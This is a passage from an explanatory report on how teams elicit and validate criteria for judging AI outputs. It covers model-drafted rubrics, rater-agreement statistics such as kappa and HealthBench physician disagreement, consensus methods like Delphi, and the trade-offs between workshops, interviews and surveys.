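With the largest model tested, the combined rubrics identified the better answer 74.5% of the time on the RewardBench-2 benchmark, compared with 64.4% for the best single-voice method. On two other benchmarks, the gains were seven and three points. Longer lists do not fully explain these gains. When the researchers had a small model write a single-voice rubric five times and pooled the results, the pooled rubric scored 43.9% on RewardBench-2, compared with 51.2% for the five roles.

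The results support asking a model for several perspectives, but they do not show that it can replace a dietitian. Fu and colleagues tested the rubrics on general preference and correctness benchmarks and never compared the rubric items with practitioners' criteria. With the small model, the "domain expert" role used alone did worst of the five roles on RewardBench-2, though it came close to the best on another benchmark. The method includes no human review, and the roles stay the same for every question.

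#### Testing the draft against good and bad answers

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, let the model revise its rubric after seeing how answers score. The method has three stages.

1. The model drafts five rubrics. A program scores answers from a stronger and a weaker model with each, and keeps the draft that separates the two best.
2. The model looks for gaps. It takes useful items from the rejected drafts and checks that the rubric covers the whole request. It then writes deliberately bad answers to see which faults the rubric overlooks. Finally, it writes an answer that meets every criterion, and a separate reviewer looks for anything still missing.
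3. The program removes items that the weaker model passes clearly more often than the stronger one. The model also flags items that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy, and these go too.

The team compared Rubricon with four other approaches, including a coding agent that could build a rubric by any method. They used each rubric to rank eight models' answers to the same question, then compared the ranking with the one from an expert's rubric. Across four benchmarks, the average rank correlation was 0.428 for Rubricon and 0.393 for the best alternative. The first draft alone achieved 0.359.

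This is a real but modest improvement, and the order often still differs from the expert's. Without a comparison between two experts' rubrics, nobody can say how close to 1 a good rubric should get. The method also assumes that the stronger model usually gives the better answer, which caused trouble for PanCanBench's check on model size. It also had some human help on two of the benchmarks, where the model had access to reasoning or answers written by experts.

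The figures do not show that Rubricon is worse than RubricRAG, because they come from different tests. Dhole and Agichtein compared scores across different questions, while Tkachenko and colleagues ranked several answers to the same question. Tkachenko and colleagues wrote their rubrics with GPT-5.1 and expect newer models to improve the results. They still recommend that human experts always review and improve the rubrics, which they say is much quicker than writing them from scratch.

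Like participants who see a finished definition, practitioners who review a model's draft criteria may approve them without noticing what is missing. It is safer for practitioners to write their own short list first and then compare it with the model's.

### Running both rounds in a workshop

A workshop can get the benefits of outputs without losing what people thought before they saw any.

1. **Write first.** The facilitator shows participants only the task, such as the request for a council summary and the transcript. Everyone writes criteria alone, and the facilitator saves a copy that nobody edits.
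2. **Show varied outputs.** These should come from several systems, and differ in length and layout as well as quality. A summary by a person is useful too, because it shows what no system has done yet. The facilitator should also include some bad ones, for instance a summary with an invented quotation, and another that is accurate but slanted.
3. **Record the reason for each change.** Participants note whether they were responding to an error, an omission, a feature they liked or a criterion that seemed too strict. For a feature, the facilitator can ask whether they would still want it if none of the systems had offered it.
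4. **Keep both versions.** The team grades the earlier outputs again with the revised criteria, then tries them on some that nobody saw in the workshop.

Rubricon gives some support for including bad outputs. Writing deliberately bad answers raised the average correlation from 0.362 to 0.388, the largest gain from any step in the first round of revision. Checking that the rubric covered the request added nothing on average. The experiment involved a model, so it is only weak evidence about people, but a person who sees only competent summaries may also forget to write a criterion against invented quotations.

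Nobody has established how many outputs people should see before choosing criteria. One of Shankar's participants thought everyone should look at 20 first, while in Szymanski's interviews there was time for three per request. Reading 20 outputs takes a few minutes if they are tweets, but could take most of an afternoon if they are council summaries. A facilitator with less time could choose six or eight that fail in different ways.

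The saved copy also helps later, when the newsroom updates its software and the editor rates the new summaries higher. The software may have improved, or she may have become more lenient. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a way to separate the two. People rated research ideas from an AI system on two occasions, along with a control idea that stayed the same. The researchers then subtracted each person's change in the control's rating from that person's later ratings. If the editor gives an unchanged summary 5 the first time and 6 the second, she would take one point off her ratings of the new summaries. The correction assumes that her standards moved equally for every summary. Using several controls, including a bad one, would be safer, because she may have become more lenient about clumsy prose but not about a missing vote.

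## What should be done when practitioners disagree?

Two nurses check the same AI-written handover note against the criterion "mentions recent changes in the patient's condition", and only one of them passes it. The team would learn more by asking both nurses why than by awarding half a point. If one took "recent" to mean the last shift and the other took it to mean the last day, they may not disagree about the note.

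*Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on people who label the same data differently, describes several ways to sort the causes of disagreement. One separates careless work, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. For criteria that practitioners will use at work, it helps to distinguish four causes that need different remedies.

| Cause | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | The nurses read "recent" differently. | Rewrite the criterion and try it on new notes. |
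| Missing context | Nobody told them whether the patient was going to a general ward or to intensive care. | Add the information to the test case. |
| Different working conditions | One hands over to colleagues who know the patient, the other to temporary staff who don't. | State where the criterion applies, or write one for each setting. |
| Different values | One wants the note to mention a patient's past drug use in case it matters, while the other puts privacy first. | Hear the reasons, decide openly and record the dissent. |

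People's explanations usually point to the cause of a disagreement, and a small test can check it. The team can define "recent" and have the nurses grade five new notes. If they now agree, the wording was probably the problem. Clearer wording won't settle a dispute about privacy, but some disputes that seem to be about values are easier to fix. In Li's workshop, people who all cared about accuracy wanted different things from internal and published summaries, so specifying who will read the summary would settle part of the argument.

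### Measuring agreement

Suppose two clinicians grade the same 100 outputs. Each passes 85, and they give the same verdict on 80. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because two people who each pass most outputs will often give the same verdict.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

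If the clinicians had each passed 85% of outputs at random, both would have passed an output 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time, and both would have failed it 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 0.745, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The two clinicians passed the same 75 outputs and failed the same five, but each also failed ten that the other passed. Kappa is so low because when one clinician failed an output, the other agreed only a third of the time, which should worry a hospital that wants to catch bad notes.

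Kappa also depends on the mix of outputs. If each clinician had passed 50 outputs and they had still agreed on 80, kappa would be 0.60. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that this problem tends to arise when more than 60% of items fall into one category, and recommends the AC1 statistic, which estimates chance agreement differently. For the original 100 outputs, AC1 is about 0.73. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* cautions that AC1 and kappa are not comparable, so the usual verbal labels for kappa values do not apply to AC1.

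Medical benchmarks often use macro-F1, which scores two graders' agreement on passes and on failures separately, then averages the two scores. Here the scores are 0.88 and 0.33, for an average of 0.61. A team could truthfully report 0.80, 0.22, 0.73 or 0.61 for the same pair of clinicians. It should also publish the four counts, so readers can see where the clinicians disagree.

### Why physicians split on HealthBench

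*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed data from OpenAI's health benchmark, in which 186 physicians made 60,896 yes/no judgements about whether chatbot answers met 34 consensus criteria. Each of the 29,511 cases combined a conversation, an answer and a criterion, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them. Since physicians judged the criterion met 77% of the time, kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, would be roughly 0.36.

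The researchers first examined why some judgements were "met" and others "not met". The criterion explained 15.8% of the variance and the physician 2.4%, which left 81.8% unexplained. Physicians therefore differed little in how strict they were overall. Seven graded unusually, but removing their votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

Disagreement accounts for only part of the 81.8% of variance that the statistical model left unexplained, because the model had no term for the individual case. If two physicians both pass a good answer and both fail a bad one, the difference between those answers counts as unexplained variance, even though the physicians agreed. The paper's other figures allow a rough correction. Physicians grading the same case split about 22% of the time, which produces a variance of about 0.11 out of a total of 0.18. So roughly a quarter of the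 unexplained variance comes from differences between cases that the physicians agreed on.

A second analysis avoids this problem by looking directly at whether physicians disagreed on a case. The criterion explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the method, so replacing a few bad criteria would not remove most of the disagreement. The wording could still be a problem, because the criteria could all be similarly vague. Criteria with more value-laden language produced slightly more disagreement.

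#### Borderline answers

Physicians disagreed more often about doubtful answers than about clearly good ones. They disagreed in 1.9% of cases where the pass rate was above 94%, and in 38.5% where it was below 50%. This difference is partly a product of the method, because the researchers measured an answer's quality using the same votes that showed the disagreement. When they left out the votes on the case in question, quality still predicted disagreement but explained only about 3% of the variance.

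Pathologists have similar trouble with borderline cases. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of breast biopsies in which agreement was 75.3% overall but 48% for atypia, abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer.

*ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, had two separate groups of physicians apply the same criteria to the same answers. The cases with the most disagreement often involved plausible answers that did not spell out when to seek emergency care, which drugs to avoid or how to follow up. For example, if a chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to "get help if it gets worse", one physician may think that covers emergency care, while another may want the answer to mention an ambulance. The team can reduce such disagreements by deciding beforehand whether an implied point counts.

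#### Missing context and medical uncertainty

For 8,526 of the cases, HealthBench also records whether a separate group of physicians thought the conversation involved uncertainty. These physicians distinguished uncertainty that more information could reduce, such as that caused by an ambiguous question or a missing detail, from real uncertainty in medicine.

| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement |
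|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Only medical uncertainty | 13.4% |
| Some uncertainty that more information could reduce | 28.0% |

Missing information was associated with 2.55 times the odds of disagreement, while medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Physicians may disagree more in the first case because they imagine different patients when details are missing. If someone asks for a safe painkiller dose without giving an age, one physician may picture a healthy adult and another a child. When the medical evidence is unsettled, both may know this and agree that the answer should mention it.

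This result is a good reason to check the test case before blaming the graders, but it is weaker evidence about how much disagreement a team could remove. The type of uncertainty explained only 3.4% of the variance, and the comparison did not adjust for which criteria the physicians were applying. Nobody added the missing details and had the physicians grade the answers again. Some test cases should also leave details out. A dietitian who wants a chatbot to ask about medical history needs a case that omits it and a criterion stating that the chatbot should ask.

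Some of the disagreement may also come from physicians who would grade the same case differently a second time. No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so the study cannot show how often this happened. In another study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, pathologists who looked again at a biopsy with atypia repeated their diagnosis only 53% of the time. A team can check for this with little extra work by including a few repeated outputs in the set each person grades.

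### What discussion does to disagreement

If the wording is clear and the context is complete, the next step is usually to let the practitioners discuss their disagreement. Discussion can quickly correct a misreading, but it can also lead people to voice agreement they would not express in private.

In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people which of three lines matched a reference line. Each participant sat among six to eight actors, most of whom gave the same wrong answer aloud before the participant's turn. *The power of social influence* (Franzen and Mader, 2023) reports that Asch's 123 participants gave a wrong answer in 36.8% of these trials. The average in 44 close replications was 25%. In the paper's own experiment, with 210 people in Bern, the rate was 33%, or 25% when participants earned money for correct answers. On political questions, participants conformed 38%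 of the time.

*Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how psychologists present this research, points out that most people's answers were still independent. Workshop participants also rarely face a unanimous group of actors. But they can't tell whether privacy matters more than completeness just by looking at a handover note, as they could with the length of a line, and people who are unsure have more reason to follow the group.

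Rank adds to the pressure. According to *Conflict in intensive care units*, a review of disputes among patients, families and staff, 71% of trainees would raise a safety threat with a senior physician, but only 20% would raise unprofessional behaviour. A junior nurse may therefore speak up about a wrong dose but not about a note that describes a patient disrespectfully.

Rank is only part of the explanation, however. *Saudi radiology trainees' insights on safety and professionalism in the workplace* describes a survey in which 81 trainees imagined seeing a colleague break sterile technique. About 67% said they would probably raise it with a nurse, 57% with a senior radiologist, and 56% with a resident, who is much closer to their own rank. The intensive-care review finds that the senior physician's inclusiveness matters more than a person's profession. A facilitator could ask senior staff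 to speak last, or put them in a separate group.

#### Talking about what everyone knows

Even a friendly group of equals can miss what only one person knows. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, had students meet in groups of four to choose between three imaginary candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the others had four each. In some groups, every member read everything. In the rest, each member read only two of A's good points but all four of A's bad ones, though the members of each group together still had all the information needed to choose A.

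Of the 18 fully informed groups, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion often made matters worse. In one version of the experiment, support for candidate B rose from 61% of members before discussion to 75% afterwards. Stasser and Titus say this happened partly because a fact that four people know is more likely to come up than a fact that one person knows. People also tend to argue for the option they already prefer.

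Clinical teams have the same problem. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000), a resident, an intern and a medical student in each of 24 teams watched different versions of a patient interview. The teams mentioned shared facts more often than facts only one member had seen, and they made more wrong diagnoses when only one member had seen each crucial fact. *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998) found that teams of three physicians made more accurate diagnoses when they pooled the facts that only one of them knew.

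A group writing criteria might lose a night nurse's knowledge in the same way. Suppose only she knows that the hospital pharmacy closes at eight, so a useful handover note should list any drugs that staff must order before then. The day staff have no reason to raise this, and if she mentions it once, the group may go back to discussing what they all know.

A reminder to share information may not be enough. Stasser and Titus told all their participants that others in the group might know different things, but the groups still failed to share much of what only some members knew. Asking someone to argue against the emerging choice can help. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, groups with such a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups in free discussion, but had more personal conflict. The facilitator can instead ask each person what happens in their job that nobody else in the room sees,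 and return to the answers later.

### The nominal group technique

In the nominal group technique, participants write down their ideas silently and then take turns sharing them, so that they commit to their ideas before the group can influence them. Once everyone's ideas are listed, the group narrows down the list. A hospital could use this technique to settle the criteria for handover notes.

1. The group discusses each item to make its meaning clear, and merges items only if the people who proposed them agree.
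2. Everyone privately chooses and ranks a few items, perhaps five. The facilitator gives five points to a first choice, four to a second and so on, then adds them up.
3. The group discusses any surprising results and may vote again.

Taking turns gets a night nurse's point about the pharmacy onto the list, and voting privately makes it easier to disagree with a senior colleague. But her point could still lose the vote, because four participants who never work nights may not rank it. The team should therefore ask about low-scoring items before dropping them, especially when an item's only voter works under different conditions from the others.

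### The Delphi method

Participants in a Delphi study never need to meet. They answer questionnaires anonymously, usually over weeks, and a coordinating team passes information between them.

1. The team recruits a panel and asks an open question, or sends a draft list of criteria.
2. It turns the answers into separate statements.
3. Panel members rate each statement, often on a scale from 1 to 9, and explain their ratings.
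4. Each member receives a summary of the group's ratings and comments alongside their own earlier answer, then rates the statements again.
5. The team stops after a fixed number of rounds or when the ratings settle. It keeps statements that meet a rule for consensus, for example that at least 75% of members rate them 7 or higher.

A hospital could use this to consult nurses on every shift without putting a junior nurse in a room with her manager. But members cannot ask one another what they meant, so the team has to notice and fix ambiguous statements.

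In a 1999 review of experiments on Delphi, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that it did better than ordinary discussion in five studies, worse in one, and equally well in two. They found no consistent evidence that it did better than other structured methods. Most of the experiments used forecasts or factual questions, whose answers researchers could check. A list of criteria has no correct answer to check against, so these experiments are weaker evidence that Delphi improves one.

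#### Can these methods manufacture consensus?

Critics object that repeated Delphi rounds can wear people down. Anonymity protects panel members from one another's reactions, but they still learn what the majority thinks. Franzen and Mader describe an early experiment by the psychologist Richard Crutchfield in which participants answered anonymously. Of 50 people under group pressure, 58% agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 19% of 40 people who answered without that pressure. The groups were small and the pressure was artificial, but the experiment is a good reason not to assume that people who move towards a panel's average have been persuaded.

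A panel can also reach consensus without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a criterion needs 75% support, and 14 of 20 members (70%) support it. If four of the six opponents are tired of being outvoted and skip the next questionnaire, support rises to 14 of 16 (87.5%).

Teams can guard against this by fixing the rule before the first round, unlike the kidney disease plan that let researchers reset its cut-offs after seeing the scores. They should report who dropped out and how they had voted, and publish the first ratings as well as the last. It also helps to show panel members the reasons for minority views and to ask anyone who changes a rating what convinced them. A good reason would be new information, such as the pharmacy's closing time, rather than the score most people gave.

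### Using the disagreement that remains

Suppose five nurses grade two systems on ten criteria. All five agree that system A meets eight criteria and fails two. Four of them pass system B on every criterion, and the fifth fails it on every criterion. Both systems receive 80% of the possible passes.

**Majority rule** gives A eight out of ten and B a perfect score. It is simple and produces a clear answer, which is enough when the dissent probably comes from careless or inconsistent grading. But it treats a 3–2 vote like a unanimous one, and it can't settle a disagreement between two graders. In the HealthBench data, 94.1% of cases had exactly two, so most disagreements were ties.

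If the only nurse who objects to B is also the only one who works nights, **separate rubrics** may make more sense. B could be suitable for day shifts and useless at night, which the majority vote would hide. The hospital should first recruit more night nurses, because one person's objections may be personal, and then check whether the night nurses agree with one another more than they agree with the day staff. If they don't, a separate rubric would add work without resolving the disagreement. Separate rubrics work best when the disagreement comes from different working conditions. If it comes from different values and the hospital can buy only one system, they may only postpone the decision.

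The third option is to **report the spread of judgements**. For A, the hospital would see two faults that everyone recognises, and could ask the developer to fix them. For B, it would see one dissent on every criterion and know whom to ask about it. Borgohain and Mariathas recommend keeping the full set of judgements for a similar reason. With only a single "correct" label, it is impossible to tell whether a model made an error or agreed with a minority of physicians.

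Disagreement can be very common. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people independently judged each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. An automated judge's yes/no verdicts scored 0.93 where all five people agreed and 0.755 where agreement was weakest. An average over all the items would hide how much worse the judge did on the disputed ones.

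After the spread is reported, the hospital still has to decide whether to use the system. It can set different rules for different criteria, for instance by accepting a majority vote on layout but reviewing any note that even one nurse considers dangerous. A named person or committee should decide disputes about values and explain the decision. If the hospital promised nurses or patients a share in that decision, they should have seats on the committee.

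## What do workshops capture that surveys miss, and the reverse?

Suppose a reporter tells an editor in a workshop that AI summaries of council meetings make every dispute sound settled. The editor might never have thought to ask about this. But she can't tell from the workshop whether 2% or 60% of reporters share the worry. A survey could measure this, as long as she already knew to include the question.

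Few studies compare workshops and surveys directly. The three below instead compare surveys with interviews and focus groups, which resemble workshops but usually lack the joint tasks. None concerns criteria for judging an AI system, but they show how answers change when people fill in a form alone, talk to an interviewer or talk in a group.

### Three methods, one piece of software

In *How to Elicit Explainability Requirements?*, Klünder (2025) asked employees of a large German IT consulting company what they wanted explained in their personnel management software. Two focus groups had six members each, 18 people gave individual interviews, and 188 gave usable answers to an online survey with open questions.

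Klünder also tested a taxonomy, a checklist of the types of things people may want explained, such as the system's behaviour, its user interface or its handling of private data. One focus group and nine interviewees saw the checklist at the start. Everyone else answered freely first, then saw the checklist and could add to their answers. The table covers the people who saw the checklist after answering freely.

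| | Focus group | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 9 | 188 |
| Different needs before the checklist | 19 | 96 | 327 |
| Total after the checklist | 27 | 133 | 364 |
| Total per person | 4.5 | 14.8 | 1.9 |
| Average time spent naming needs | 26 minutes | 20 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Different needs per hour of everyone's time | 4.5 | 11.5 | 9.3 |

The survey yielded the most needs overall, but each interviewee contributed far more than each survey respondent. Repetition explains little of that gap, because even when repeated needs are counted, an interviewee named about 16 and a survey respondent named 2.5.

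The focus group did badly mainly because its six members had to share the time, and Klünder counted the time of the five who were listening as well as the one speaking. Together they named slightly more than one need a minute, compared with about 0.8 for an interviewee. Listening may be worth the time if it changes what people think, which a count of needs doesn't measure.

The methods also produced somewhat different mixes of needs. Needs about domain knowledge, the subject matter behind the software, made up 41% of the interview list but 28% of the survey list. All nine needs about business matters came from the survey. The focus group's list was so short that two needs made up 7% of it, so its percentages mean little.

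Only 25 needs appeared in both the interviews and the survey, while 105 appeared only in the interviews and 336 only in the survey. Klünder concludes that the methods bring out different perspectives and recommends combining them. That may be right, but the overlap could also be small because most needs were rare. The survey's 471 answers contained 364 different needs. If employees could name many hundreds of needs and each names only a few, two identical surveys of different employees might also overlap very little. Klünder would have needed a second survey to see how much of the gap came from the method.

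In Klünder's study, interviewees who saw the checklist late named 26% more distinct needs than those who had it from the start, although both groups spent about 20 minutes on the task. This fits Nguyen and colleagues' advice to hold back a definition until people have said what they think. But Klünder ran no statistical tests, and with nine people in each group, a few talkative ones could have produced the difference.

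The study has other weaknesses. One engineer classified the needs and consulted a colleague only when unsure. The focus groups met in person, while everyone else took part online. *Comparing Interview and Focus Group Data Collected in Person and Online* reports mixed evidence on whether that difference changes the data. Of the 895 people who started the survey, 277 finished it and 188 gave usable answers. Many quit around the introduction to explainability, so the results come mostly from patient or interested employees.

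### Whose time counts?

Klünder counted the hours that participants and moderators spent in the sessions, but not the time spent on transcription and analysis. By that measure, interviews were the most efficient method, and *From Quality Properties to Practice* (2026), a guideline for explainability requirements, repeats this result. In *Participatory methods used in the evaluation of medical devices* (Woudstra, Tummers and colleagues, 2024), a Dutch team instead counted the researchers' hours from preparation to analysis and found that interviews took by far the most time.

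The team wanted views on a new device for operating on brain haemorrhages. Patients, relatives, health professionals and policy experts took part, each in only one of the three methods.

| | Focus groups | Interviews | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | 17 | 43 |
| Themes | 34 | 58 | 42 |
| Themes that no other method produced | 4 | 19 | 9 |
| Researchers' hours | 95 | 315 | 81 |
| Hours per theme | 2.8 | 5.4 | 1.9 |

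Even without the 140 hours of transcription, most of which software can now do, interviews would take about twice as long as either alternative. The 28 interviews, most of them an hour long, also gave people much more time to talk than the five focus groups, which together lasted less than four hours. The extra time let people go into detail, for example about which patients the next clinical trial should include. A longer series of focus groups might have produced some of the same detail.

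Woudstra and colleagues also coded how participants interacted. In the second round of focus groups, which mixed patients, professionals and policy experts, 18% of the coded contributions expressed agreement and 8% expressed support. The interviews consisted almost entirely of questions and answers. The researchers therefore suggest using focus groups to reach a joint decision quickly, although some of the agreement may have been conformity.

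However, people can respond to one another without meeting. In the second round of interviews, the interviewer told each person what others had said, without naming anyone. The share of themes that more than one type of participant discussed rose from 25% to 58% in the interviews and from 16% to 35% in the focus groups. Part of the rise in the interviews was automatic, because the interviewer chose which views to pass on.

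In *Revealing barriers and facilitators to use a new genetic test*, Rhebergen, Visser and colleagues (2012) asked 80 student nurses in Amsterdam what would make them take or refuse an imaginary test for susceptibility to hand eczema. The researchers continued each method until several sessions or questionnaires in a row added nothing new.

Five focus groups with 33 students produced 30 different considerations, and 15 interviews produced 29. Each focus group lasted about two hours and each interview about 45 minutes, so the focus groups took roughly 66 hours of the students' time in total and the interviews 11. The person asking the questions spent about as long on either method, 10 hours on the focus groups and 11 on the interviews. A hospital that has to take nurses off the ward would probably prefer interviews, but one that is short of researchers has little reason to prefer them.

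The 32 questionnaires produced only 21 considerations. In both the focus groups and the interviews, at least a tenth of the students raised the security of their DNA and test results without prompting, but nobody did on the questionnaire. Someone with only the written answers could have concluded that student nurses don't worry about privacy. The researchers already had the topic on a list from earlier studies, so they could ask about it directly in the next part of the questionnaire. A team working on a new kind of AI tool may have no such list.

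### The case against surveys

Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, object to how AI researchers use surveys to find out what people value. They reviewed 44 papers reporting surveys about AI and reflected on their own pilot survey of 282 people in six countries.

Their main objection is that a survey's questions reflect the assumptions of the people who wrote them. This is clearest with fixed options, where respondents can only choose from what the designers thought of. But the researchers also found assumptions in the pilot, which used mostly open questions. They had asked how AI could benefit people and put them at risk, which treats the ethics of AI as a matter of consequences. They could have asked what rules an AI system should follow, or what a "generous" AI would be like. Similarly, an editor who asks how accurate and useful the summaries are leaves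 little room for a reporter to say that sitting through the meeting is part of the job.

Respondents may also read a word differently from the person who wrote it. The pilot asked people for a "story" they had heard about AI. Before the launch, the researchers reviewed the draft with people who knew the countries they hoped to cover, and learned that in Japan a "story" might mean either a factual event or gossip. In 38 of the 44 papers, the authors reported no test of their materials, though some may have tested them without saying so.

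A third objection to surveys is that respondents usually can't ask what a question means, see the results or dispute how the researchers interpret them. This matters most if a hospital has promised its nurses a say in how it judges the software.

Surveys also have practical problems. *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours* (2025) notes that many people put little effort into web surveys. Tahaei and colleagues threw out 12 of their 300 responses because the text appeared to come from an AI system or a website. They collected those responses in 2023, and AI-written answers have since become harder to spot.

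As the Geneva ratings suggested, people also tend to approve of whatever is on the list. Ahmad, Abdelrazek and colleagues (2023), in *Requirements Practices and Gaps When Engineering Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence Systems*, drew up a list of practices from research and from guidelines by companies such as Google, Microsoft and Apple. They then asked 29 professionals which of these practices teams should address when setting requirements for AI software. Most participants agreed with all of them, and the researchers concluded that teams should include them all. Klünder calls this tendency a "why-not mentality", in which users say yes to any explanation they are offered because they see no drawback.

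These criticisms are a good reason to distrust a survey that hasn't been piloted. But Tahaei and colleagues did not measure how far the problems distorted any particular result, and they looked mainly at surveys of the public about AI in general. Nurses on one ward answering questions about a note they read every day are less likely to misunderstand the subject.

Some of these criticisms also apply to workshops. Li and colleagues chose the six values that their journalists discussed, and Bjelogrlic and colleagues chose the cards that their Geneva panel sorted. In a workshop, though, a participant who dislikes the choices can say so, and the facilitator can change the plan. Tahaei and colleagues still want researchers to use surveys, but suggest designing them with the people who will answer them and combining them with qualitative work.

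### What a large sample can show

A workshop of 23 people is far too small to answer questions about differences between groups. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compares survey responses from three groups in the United States: a sample that matched the census on characteristics such as age and race (516 people), crowdworkers who do small online tasks for pay (607), and people who work on AI (140). These counts exclude inattentive respondents. The paper calls the last group "AI practitioners", but they are closer to the developers of a clinical tool than to the nurses who use it.

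Respondents picked the five most important values from a list of 12, rated some of them for particular uses such as medical diagnosis or film recommendations, and chose between conflicting values. In the public sample, 76% put safety in their top five. The AI professionals chose safety and performance less often than the public did, and fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often. They also rated most values as less important, by up to about a tenth of the scale after the researchers adjusted for respondents' backgrounds.

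A large sample also lets researchers look for explanations. About 52% of the AI professionals described themselves as liberal, compared with 26% of the public, and this accounted for roughly 27% of the difference between the two groups' views of fairness. People who had experienced discrimination were no more likely than others to put fairness ahead of performance, contrary to what many workshop organisers might expect. An organiser who invited a few of them to speak up for fairness might have chosen the wrong people without any way to find out.

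The survey addresses some of Tahaei and colleagues' objections. Jakesch and colleagues tested their explanations of the values in four pilots with 320 people in total, and replaced "non-maleficence" with "safety" because participants did not understand it. They also made people choose, so nobody could call every value important.

Respondents to the survey by Jakesch and colleagues had to choose in the researchers' terms. The survey described a fair AI system as one that "treats all people equally", so somebody who thinks fairness sometimes requires treating people differently, because their needs differ, could not express that in the rating itself. Nguyen's workshop participants recognised that ignoring such differences can do harm. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how the groups understood the values or which other values they would have added, and they recommend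 interviews or focus groups for that.

The AI professionals were also volunteers, most of whom answered a call on Twitter, so they may not be typical of the profession. Because there were only 140 of them, the survey is better evidence that the groups differ than of exactly how much.

### How much can a small group reveal?

A little arithmetic shows what a workshop is likely to miss. If a share p of all practitioners holds a concern, and a team picks n of them at random, the chance that at least one person in the room holds it is

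1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5% of practitioners hold a concern, the chance that a workshop of 23 randomly chosen practitioners includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.95²³, or 69%. The table gives the chance for other cases.

| Share who hold the concern | Group of 4 | Workshop of 23 | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 21% | 63% |
| 5% | 19% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 34% | 91% | over 99% |
| 20% | 59% | 99% | over 99% |

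A participant who holds a concern also has to mention it. If only half of those who hold a concern shared by 5% of practitioners would bring it up, the chance that a workshop of 23 hears it falls to 44%. Splitting a workshop into small groups covers more topics, but fewer people discuss each one. In the journalism workshop, only three or four people discussed each topic. If we treat the participants as a random sample, there was at most a 19% chance that the summarization group included someone with a given concern about summaries that 5% of practitioners hold.

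Fugard and Potts (2015), in *Supporting thinking on sample sizes for thematic analyses*, provide a tool for planning how many participants a study needs. If 10% of people would express a theme, they calculate that a team needs 29 participants for an 80% chance of hearing it at least twice. Two mentions are useful because a single one may be a slip or a private grievance.

Braun and Clarke (2016), in *(Mis)conceptualising themes, thematic analysis, and other problems*, object that the formula applies quantitative logic to exploratory research, and fear that funders and reviewers will treat its answers as requirements. Their objection has some force for workshops in particular, because the formula assumes that people arrive with their concerns already formed. Some criteria only take shape in discussion, as the rule about exclusion may have done in Nguyen's workshops. The formula is still a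 useful warning against treating silence as evidence that a problem is absent. A problem that nobody mentions in a workshop of 23 could easily affect one practitioner in 20.

#### From a show of hands to a percentage

A small group is weak evidence of how common a view is. In Geneva, probably 21 of 25 people called human review essential. If they had been a random sample of a large workforce, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 65% to 94%. The hospital could then be fairly sure that a majority agreed, but it couldn't tell whether the true figure was two thirds or nine tenths. A random sample of 400 would have a margin of error of at most about five percentage points.

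Comparing groups takes more people. Suppose 75% of night nurses and 60% of day nurses want a handover note to list drugs that staff must order before the pharmacy closes. A team would need about 150 nurses from each shift to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The study of student nurses shows how misleading a small group's answers can be. Only 40% of the 15 interviewees said they would take the eczema test, compared with 73% in the focus groups and 78% on the questionnaire. The method may have affected the answers, or the interviews may have attracted more sceptical students. Either way, a researcher who did only the interviews would have reported that most student nurses were unwilling or unsure.

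All these margins assume random selection, but volunteers are not a random sample. Suppose a newspaper group sends a questionnaire to 1,000 reporters, 400 reply, and 84% of those (336 people) want every vote in the summary. If none of the other 600 agreed, the true share would be 34%, and if all of them did, it would be 94%. Neither extreme is likely, but the true uncertainty is larger than the five-point margin, which doesn't account for the people who didn't reply. Raising the response rate may therefore help more than sending the questionnaire to more people.

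The same reasoning can be reassuring in a small organisation. If 25 of a newsroom's 30 reporters vote and 21 of them want a criterion, then between 70% and 87% of all the reporters want it, whatever the other five think. An editor who only needs criteria for her own newsroom may be able to ask everyone, which would avoid the sampling problem.

### Choosing a method

| What the team needs | Workshop | Interviews | Survey |
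|---|---|---|---|
| New criteria | Can produce ideas that nobody had beforehand, but people share the time | Most ideas per person | Few ideas per person, and only from open questions |
| Reasons | Participants can question one another | The interviewer can follow up at length | Short comments at best |
| Trade-offs | People can argue over a case and look for a compromise | Shows how one person weighs a case | Can make everyone choose, but only between set options |
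| How common a view is | Weak evidence | Weak evidence | Good evidence if the sample is random and most people reply |
| Differences between groups | Can suggest them | Can suggest them | Can measure them with enough people in each group |
| Anonymity | Colleagues hear who said what, although votes can be private | Only the researcher needs to know | Can be complete |
| Cost | Many people must be free at once | Most researcher time | Much work to design, little for each extra person |
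| Repeating it later | Results depend on the group and the facilitator | Results depend partly on the interviewer | Easy, if the wording stays the same |

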